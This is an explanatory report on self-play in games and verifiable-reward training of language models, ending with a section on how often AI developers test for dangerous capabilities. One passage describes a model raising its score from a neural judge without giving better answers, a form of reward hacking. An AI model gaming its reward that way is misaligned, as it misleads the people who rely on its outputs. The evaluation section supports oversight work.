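| After 27 days in the league | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days in the league | Above 99.8%, Grandmaster level with all three races |

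This is a very high level, but the tests do not show that AlphaStar was superhuman. An earlier version had beaten good professionals in private matches but then lost its live match to one. Vinyals and colleagues note that anonymous games do not measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

The researchers measured the value of human data in a simplified version of the project, with one map and one race. On their rating scale, a player that does nothing scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418.

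| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent played worse than the "very easy" opponent. Starting from human play improved it surprisingly little over imitation alone. Most of the further gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training. These runs were much shorter than the full one, so self-play from random weights might still work with far more compute or better exploration.

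### Diplomacy: strong among copies, ordinary among people

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Because the players start about equally strong, it is very hard to win without help from others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

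In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an early agent on more than 150,000 human games and then by self-play. Self-play made the agent stronger against other self-play agents but weaker against agents that imitated humans.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned without any human games. DORA's training cycle was much like AlphaZero's, but instead of using tree search, it looked one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium. The researchers first tested it in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where it scored 87% over 26 games against top human players of that version, or 78% after a correction for luck.

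In theory, an exact equilibrium strategy for this two-player game would be unbeatable on average, but DORA only approximated one. The researchers trained several programs to exploit it, and the strongest won 90.5% of its games against DORA, or 85.8% when DORA looked for additional candidate moves during play. Like KataGo, DORA was superhuman against ordinary opponents but vulnerable to programs trained to beat it.

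The researchers then trained DORA for the full seven-player game. They tested it against SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games, and against a second DORA agent trained from different random weights. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another. Scores depend on how many supply centers each player holds at the end, and equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%.

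| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games, then self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games, then self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

Each agent did badly among players with different habits. This was not simply because DORA was weak, since SearchBot should then have done well among six copies of it. Even the two DORA runs, which used the same method, did not work well together, apparently because they had settled on different conventions, such as which unit should attack and which should support it.

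StarCraft and Diplomacy agents needed human data for different reasons. AlphaStar used human games to find good strategies that it was unlikely to discover by chance, so more compute or better exploration might replace those games. A Diplomacy agent has to learn which conventions its human partners follow, and self-play alone contains no information about those conventions.

OpenAI Five trained only with copies of itself, but it could still play on a team with humans, and its testers reported feeling supported. OpenAI had expected such teamwork to need special training. Dota 2 teammates always share the same goal, whereas Diplomacy players have to work out who will help them and for how long.

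### Diplodocus and Cicero: staying close to human play

Diplodocus, which Bakhtin and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper, kept the self-play but added a penalty for unusual behavior. They first trained a network to imitate human players. If τ(a) is the probability that this network gives to move a, and π(a) is the probability that the agent gives to it, the agent tries to maximize

expected score − λ · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/τ(a))

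where the sum runs over all moves. The sum is zero when the agent plays exactly like the imitation network and grows as the agent favors moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' behavior is fixed, the best choice is to make π(a) proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected score.

If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B's expected score is 0.2 higher, the agent still plays A 88% of the time with λ = 1. With λ = 0.1, it plays A 55% of the time, and with λ = 0.01, it almost always plays B. An unusual move therefore has to be clearly better before the agent will choose it. Diplodocus modeled other players with a mixture of λ values, some of which kept their predicted play close to human habits. It chose its own moves with a low λ, which let it depart further from those habits.

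The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent.

| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank among 43 players with at least five games |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA, which had beaten top humans one-on-one, was about average in this group. Diplodocus did twice as well, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best human players.

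Cicero, Meta's next agent, played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues used 125,261 human games, 40,408 of which included conversations. Cicero predicted everyone's moves from the board and the messages, then planned its own move and the moves it wanted from its partners. A language model turned these plans into messages, and filters removed messages that made no sense or gave away too much. The planning part learned through self-play, again with a penalty for moving too far from human behavior.

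Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, against 82 people according to Meta. Its average score was more than double theirs. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, which is the level of a strong human player but not superhuman.

### Later results and a comparison with Go

Some newer agents need less human help. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players cannot see most of the map. The agent trained by self-play without human games, hand-written intermediate rewards or a league of different agents. Over two months it held first place in the public one-on-one rankings and beat the strongest humans. Hidden information alone therefore does not make human data necessary, although Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II.

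*TStarBot-X* (2020) reports another league run in StarCraft II, which lasted 57 days and produced an agent that won 11 of 12 games against Grandmaster players, some of whom played over a slow connection. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still treats AlphaStar as the milestone for that game. In no-press Diplomacy, *DipLLM* (2025) presents a language-model agent that outperformed Cicero with 1.5% of the data Cicero needed.

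The table compares AlphaGo Zero's three-day run with the best-known agent for each of the other games.

| | Go: AlphaGo Zero | Dota 2: OpenAI Five | StarCraft II: AlphaStar | Diplomacy: Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Exact rules, also used to look ahead | The game itself, at about half speed | The game itself, 16,000 matches at once per agent | Exact rules for moves, but only a model of how people respond |
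| Information | Everything visible | Partly hidden | Partly hidden | Board visible, orders and messages secret |
| Players | 2 | 2 teams of 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Human data | None | Almost none, but hand-written rewards and rules | 971,000 games | 125,261 games |
| Training time | 3 days | 180 days over ten months; 2 months when repeated | 44 days after imitation | — |
| Result | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Beat the world champions 2–0 in a restricted game | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Top 10% of players with more than one game |

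## Language models trained without human answers

The strongest StarCraft II and Diplomacy agents each learned from more than a hundred thousand human games, but language models start from far more human data. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, in a stage called pretraining. Since 2024 they have put much more effort into a later stage that is more like AlphaGo Zero's training. The model attempts math and programming problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy. A training signal that a program can compute automatically is called a verifiable reward.

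AlphaGo Zero had an opponent of exactly the right strength, a correct result for every game and an exact simulator. Three systems from 2024 and 2025 replaced these in different ways.

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Absolute Zero Reasoner | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Pretrained language model | Pretrained language model | Pretrained language model |
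| In place of the opponent | Itself | A fixed collection of questions | Tasks that the model sets itself | Millions of translated problems and variants of hard ones |
| In place of the game result | The rules of Go | A program that checks final answers and runs code | A program that runs code | A program that checks every step of a proof |
| Simulator while choosing moves | The rules of Go | None | None | The proof checker |

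### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experiment by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to test whether a model could learn to reason without imitating human solutions. DeepSeek started from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for clearly separating its reasoning from its answer, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

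Training compares the 16 answers to a question with one another. If a correct answer counts as r = 1 and a wrong one as r = 0, each answer gets an advantage

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

and training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the others. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success most strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

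Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. On MATH, a set of problems in five levels of difficulty, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90 to 95%, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

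The run took about 198 hours, just over eight days, on 512 GPUs. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, not counting pretraining. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers, close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run (4.9 million).

At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. R1-Zero has no tree search, so writing out more reasoning is the only way it can use more computation on a problem. Someone who saw only the accuracy curve might have mistaken the effect of the longer limit for a sudden insight.

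DeepSeek's best-known observation about the run is that the model began to write "wait" and go back over its own work, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Some of that increase may also have come from the extra room for reasoning. By contrast, a wider group of words associated with checking and correcting, such as "mistake" and "verify", gradually became five to seven times as common.

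R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rather than from random behavior. An untrained network would produce meaningless strings of tokens and almost never a correct answer, so it would have nothing to learn from. DeepSeek-V3-Base had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of math and code, and could already solve about one AIME problem in six. According to DeepSeek, this data helped the model produce plausible attempts for the later training to select from. DeepSeek also found that some web pages in the data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have indirectly learned from other AI systems.

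The base model's training data could also have included the test problems. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with them, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. Memorization is still unlikely to explain most of the improvement. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad, held after DeepSeek had collected the pretraining data. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 43.2%.

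### Models that set their own tasks

R1-Zero's questions came from people and did not get harder as the model improved. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tasks the model wrote for itself. Its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses one language model as both the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which tries to complete them.

Every task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second number. The solver might have to do any of the following:

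- predict the output for the input [5, 2, 9], which is 5;
- find an input that makes the program return 5;
- write the program, given a description and several examples of inputs and outputs.

A Python interpreter runs each proposed program to get the correct output, and rejects programs that crash, use certain risky functions or give different results when run twice. It then checks the solver's answer. When the solver has to find an input, any input that produces the right output counts as correct.

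The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s over several attempts. It is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and 1 − s otherwise. A task that the solver completes once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it completes seven times earns 0.125. This reward pushes the proposer toward tasks that the solver can only just manage, so the difficulty can rise as the solver improves, much as AlphaGo Zero's opponent got stronger as AlphaGo Zero improved.

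Zhao and colleagues started the process with one program that returns its input unchanged. They trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and tested them on human-written coding and math problems. The table gives averages over several tests for models that had already specialized in code.

| Model size (weights) | Coding before | Coding after | Math before | Math after | Overall gain |
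|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
| 7 billion | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| 14 billion | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 13.2 |

The larger models gained more. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the others kept improving. The 7-billion-parameter model's overall average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems.

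This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because some models trained on human-written math problems still did better in math, with averages of up to 45.8. When Zhao and colleagues started from the general version of Qwen2.5 instead of the coding version, the overall average after self-play was about 46.8. The chat model that Qwen's developers had made from the same base averaged 46.7. Tasks the model set itself replaced human-written ones without much loss, but they did not take the model far beyond what ordinary training achieves.

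### Why these loops stall

Later systems of this kind often improve for a while and then get worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes several that improved rapidly at first, then became unstable and collapsed within a few rounds as the proposer increasingly set trivial or unsolvable tasks.

One cause is an unreliable way of judging answers. R-Zero, a 2025 system, takes the solver's most common answer as correct instead of running code to find the right one. It rewards the proposer for questions near the limit of the solver's ability. If the solver usually makes the same mistake on a question, it will learn to make that mistake more often. The method also favors questions on which the solver's answers disagree, where a majority vote is least reliable.

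Repetition is another problem. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which tasks look varied but require the same skills. If a system checks for repetition only within the current batch, the proposer can cycle back to old tasks, much as naive self-play cycles through strategies in rock-paper-scissors. If the system compares only the wording, an old problem with a new story looks new.

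According to a study highlighted in a 2026 review, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, these loops survive because of two safeguards: control over which tasks enter the training data, and a reward tied to something outside the model. The study reports that the loops normally collapse when either safeguard fails. Go has both built in, because a player cannot change the rules to make the game easier.

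Researchers are still working on how to keep self-play loops for language models improving. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and the solver, and *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026) addresses the same problem. No such loop has yet matched AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of improvement from a single set of rules.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, is the closest successor to AlphaZero. It works in Lean, a language precise enough for a program to check every step of a proof. Lean serves two of the functions that the rules serve in Go. It accepts only correct proofs, and during the search it computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step.

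Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes a system that combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method. The system searches through possible proof steps the way AlphaZero searches through moves. When it finds a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, training reinforces the steps that led to it, which helps the system solve harder problems later.

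People have written few problems in Lean, so DeepMind used another language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language. This produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025), a press release for the AlphaProof paper. Some translations changed the problem's meaning, but *AlphaProof and the IMO* points out that this did little harm because DeepMind only needed many problems stated in Lean. AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so it can learn even from a translation that turned a true statement into a false one.

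In July 2024, DeepMind tried its systems on that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which people had translated into Lean. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

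The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for the others, including time for more training. When AlphaProof could not solve a problem, it generated variations, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original. Rute (2024), summarizing an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, gives examples of these variations, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit.

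AlphaProof's weights therefore changed during the exam. A test normally measures a finished network, but this result also reflected up to three days of practice on the test problem. A developer who tested the starting network for an hour would have correctly concluded that it could not solve the hardest problem, but the same system would have solved it by the end of the week.

Formal proofs did not keep their advantage in this competition for long. A year later, an experimental OpenAI language model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems, enough for gold. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits and without tools. Three former Olympiad medalists graded them.

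### New abilities or more reliable ones?

AlphaGo Zero could not have won by chance with its starting weights. R1-Zero's case is less clear, because a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts already has the ability in some sense. Training might teach a model to solve new problems, or only make it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Researchers often call the second effect sharpening.

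Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem with p = 1% has a 92% chance of being solved within 256 attempts. If training adds new abilities, the trained model should be ahead of its base model even at large k. If training only sharpens, the base model should catch up.

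The base models caught up with the trained models and usually overtook them. The table shows one 7-billion-weight model over the course of training on competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

| Training steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 9.9% | 67.2% |
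| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training nearly tripled the share of new problems the model solved on its first attempt, but when allowed 256 attempts per problem, it solved fewer than it had before training. Most of the first-attempt gain came in the first 150 training steps. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16 percentage points on the practice problems but by only 3 on new ones.

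In another comparison, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model could not, but failed to solve four that the base model could.

A model given 256 attempts at a problem will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The base model had at least one attempt with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did on 23 of 25. The programming results agree with the math results, and passing a set of code tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

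Yue and colleagues attribute the contrast with AlphaGo Zero to the number of possible outputs. A language model can produce so many different texts that it has to rely on its pretraining to write anything sensible. Attempts that depart far from what it learned in pretraining usually make no sense and earn no reward, so training keeps the model close to where it started.

Under the advantage formula, a language model gets no useful information from a problem if it fails every attempt, whereas a Go program gets some from its first game because one of two random players always wins. Suppose R1-Zero had a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving some problem on each attempt. It made 16 attempts each time a question came up and went through its questions 1.6 times on average, so its chance of solving the problem even once during the whole run was about 0.3%.

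### Replies and later tests

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from changes to the training method. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed the problem of all-failed attempts. They had a model try each problem 256 times to find the limit of its ability, gave it a teacher model's worked solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and then continued with ordinary training. They did this three times. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary training.

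This result also supports part of Yue and colleagues' view. They had found that a model can gain new abilities by imitating a stronger one, and Cai and colleagues' method includes a little imitation. The result shows that a small amount of outside help can make a large difference, but not that training on checked answers alone would have been enough.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used no teacher. It changed the quantity that training maximizes and compared the result with standard training on a model with 4 billion weights. With 4,096 attempts per problem, the model trained with the new method solved three problems from the 2025 AIME that neither the base model nor the model trained the standard way could solve. Three is a small number, but there should be none if training only sharpens abilities the base model already has.

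Other researchers argue that the early studies stopped training too soon. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that a model first concentrates on solutions that already work, which narrows the range of problems it can solve. It proposes that with more training, the model explores less likely solutions and the range widens again. The table above stops at 450 training steps, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400.

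Tests from late 2026 give this idea limited support. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Early training mainly taught the model to put its answers in the required format. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under a lenient standard for format. They conclude that long training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

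*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training such models, reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while its trained version solved 19. The team canceled a longer run because of this result. With only 30 problems, a difference of one means little, and the canceled run could have tested whether longer training helps. The account notes that the team did not try the special methods developed for long runs.

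Researchers can also get much of the benefit without training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly resampled a base model's answers, guided by the probabilities the model itself assigned, and matched the performance of a trained model. This would be hard to explain if the trained model relied on abilities that the base model lacked.

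The results of these comparisons depend on how researchers run them. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that the gap between base and trained models often shrinks when both get the same number of attempts, and that some reported failures came from limits on answer length or from test problems with no solution. Most of the experiments also use problems from school competitions and models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, which are far smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They therefore provide little evidence about what much larger runs can add.

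### How sharpening can produce new abilities

The distinction between learning new skills and sharpening existing ones matters less for long tasks, because improvements at each step multiply. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers a problem with five steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time (0.7^5), even though training has only sharpened the individual steps.

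The effect grows with the number of steps. For a task with 100 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from about 1 in 38,000 to 37%. The first figure is too low to measure reliably in any practical number of attempts. In real tasks, a model can notice and correct mistakes, but a long task can still go from practically impossible to routine without the model learning any new kind of step.

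Training can also make a model worse at some things. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that because training maximizes the average reward, it may make the model better at common kinds of problems but worse at rare ones. This fits the decline that Yue and colleagues saw at 256 attempts.

Sharpening is in some ways good news for anyone testing a model. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, 256 attempts by the base model were enough to show most of what the trained model could later do. With a single attempt, the base model would have scored 10%. The same method would not have revealed AlphaGo Zero's later skill, because its starting network played random moves. Repeated attempts give a useful warning only if the task is short enough for the base model to complete occasionally and someone can recognize a success.

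### Tasks without a checker

A program can check a number or run code, but it cannot determine whether an essay is good. DeepSeek tested its later model, R1, after each stage of training, which helps show how far training on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. It first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then trained the model on problems with checkable answers, much as it had trained R1-Zero. Later stages added other examples and rewards for answers that people would prefer.

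| Test | How graders score it | Before training on checkable problems | After it | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Correct answers | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Code passes tests | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | Correct answers | 74.1% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Correct answers | 17.8% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
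| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | Another AI model compares answers | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | Another AI model compares answers | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

Training on checkable problems raised the AIME score by 15 points. On the two tests of open-ended requests, one score rose by about 6 points and the other fell by about 4, so there was no clear gain. The large improvements on those tests came later, mostly in the final stage, which used rewards based on preferences. Some of the gains in the upper rows reversed earlier drops, since R1-Zero had already scored 77.9% on the AIME and 30.3% on SimpleQA.

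After eight days of training on math and code, R1-Zero had the most uneven results. It was excellent at competition problems, scoring 77.9% on the AIME against 39.2% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3. But it was a poor general assistant, scoring only 24.7% on AlpacaEval against DeepSeek-V3's 70.0%.

Gains spread more easily between subjects whose answers can be checked. The Absolute Zero Reasoner was trained only on code, yet its 7-billion-parameter versions gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in math. Models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in math, so the amount of transfer depends heavily on the training method.

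Developers can train on open-ended tasks by using another neural network as the judge, as DeepSeek did in R1's final stage. But a model can learn to score higher with such a judge without giving better answers. When DeepSeek trained for too long with its network for judging helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps. DeepMind could train its Go program on game results for as long as it kept the computers running, because the program could raise its reward only by winning more games.

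*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for the same unevenness across the whole field. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that models trained to reason at length were improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures rely heavily on math and programming, so Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up where answers are hard to check.

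The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. A program can score these tasks too, so the difference cannot be due to a lack of automatic checking. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained their models for this kind of setting. Automatic checking makes rapid training possible, but the gains also depend on which tasks developers choose to train on.

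## How much can change between two tests of an AI model

AlphaGo Zero's training system could test a new checkpoint every six minutes. Companies that build general-purpose models test much less often. They schedule tests by the amount of training compute, by the calendar or by release date, and how much a model can change between tests depends heavily on which rule they use.

### When developers test

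Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set an unusually exact testing schedule in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023). It promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. It would check for dangers such as substantial help with biological weapons, or early signs that a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. If a model came close to a dangerous level before the company had the right protections in place, Anthropic would pause training.

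Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a company doubles its compute and a new training method gets three times as much out of each unit, effective compute rises sixfold, but a rule based on raw compute would count only the doubling. In Go, KataGo reached ELF OpenGo's level with about a fiftieth of the compute. A developer who switched from ELF OpenGo's method to KataGo's on the same chips would have increased effective compute about fiftyfold, or nearly three fourfold steps at once, and a rule based on raw compute would have missed the increase.

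The three-month rule covered improvements made after the main training, such as better tools and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) adds that its latest round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), kept both intervals and said that the tests and the decision based on them should ideally take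 no more than about a month.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the compute interval. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this version, each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all public models, and internal ones if they could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

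These are deadlines for publishing, and none of them requires a test at a particular point in a training run. Tests during training have probably still continued, since a recent Anthropic system card (the report it publishes with a new model) has a section on "iterative model evaluations".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets no fixed interval for its risk tests. Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs tests that can be repeated on a large scale, and it may also assess risks at other times, including during development. It treats a single round's result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it may act as if the model has.

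Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework, the other document that governs these decisions. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model from rewards. AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were both trained this way, so the proposal covers the runs that most resemble self-play.

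Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, resembled Anthropic's early policy. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The choice between scheduling tests by compute and by calendar matters most when the pace of progress changes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if progress were twice as fast.

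| Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a fourfold increase | Increase in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 3-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 9-fold |

If progress sped up, a test every six months would cover a much larger change, whereas a fourfold rule would make the tests more frequent. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly over time, though not yet at double the earlier rate.

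### Safety buffers

If a model is tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, it could become dangerous just after passing one test, and the next might come too late. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with this by designing the tests to give an early warning. The company aimed for a buffer of sixfold effective compute between the level that triggered a warning and the level it was worried about.

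If a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of D, the warning level is D/6. In the worst case, one test finds the model just below D/6, and the next test comes after effective compute has grown fourfold, to just below two-thirds of D. The second test sets off the warning, and effective compute can still grow by half before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic made the sixfold buffer larger than the fourfold interval between tests so that it could keep training safely while the tests were running.

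If progress were steady, the growth in effective compute during a month of testing would stay within that margin. Effective compute rises by 20% in a month if it grows ninefold a year, and by 44% if it grows 81-fold. Growth within a single training run may exceed the margin, because a run that has lasted one month on fixed hardware doubles its total compute in the next month.

The policy also said that if a test found a model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, have senior staff decide whether to delete them, and then change the policy, for example by testing more often.

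To use a buffer, testers have to know what a model looks like when it has had only a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute. Anthropic gave up the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support it. In one domain, its tests had never been designed to establish the buffer, and it had relied on observations and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limit of its analysis that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

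### The fourfold rule on AlphaGo Zero's three days

AlphaGo Zero is a convenient test case for the fourfold rule. DeepMind used the same method throughout the 72-hour run, and if the hardware did a constant amount of work per hour, compute grew in proportion to time. If the last test came at the end of the run, the earlier ones would fall at 18 hours, 4.5 hours and about 1.1 hours.

| Test | What a tester would have found |
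|---|---|
| 1.1 hours | Play that is still close to random |
| 4.5 hours | A beginner, slightly past the stage of grabbing every capture |
| 18 hours | A program just learning the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 72 hours | A program that beats AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |

The 18-hour test comes well before hour 36, when AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee. By the next test, AlphaGo Zero is about 760 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. Someone who followed the rule exactly would have seen a mediocre program at one test and a program that no human could beat at the next.

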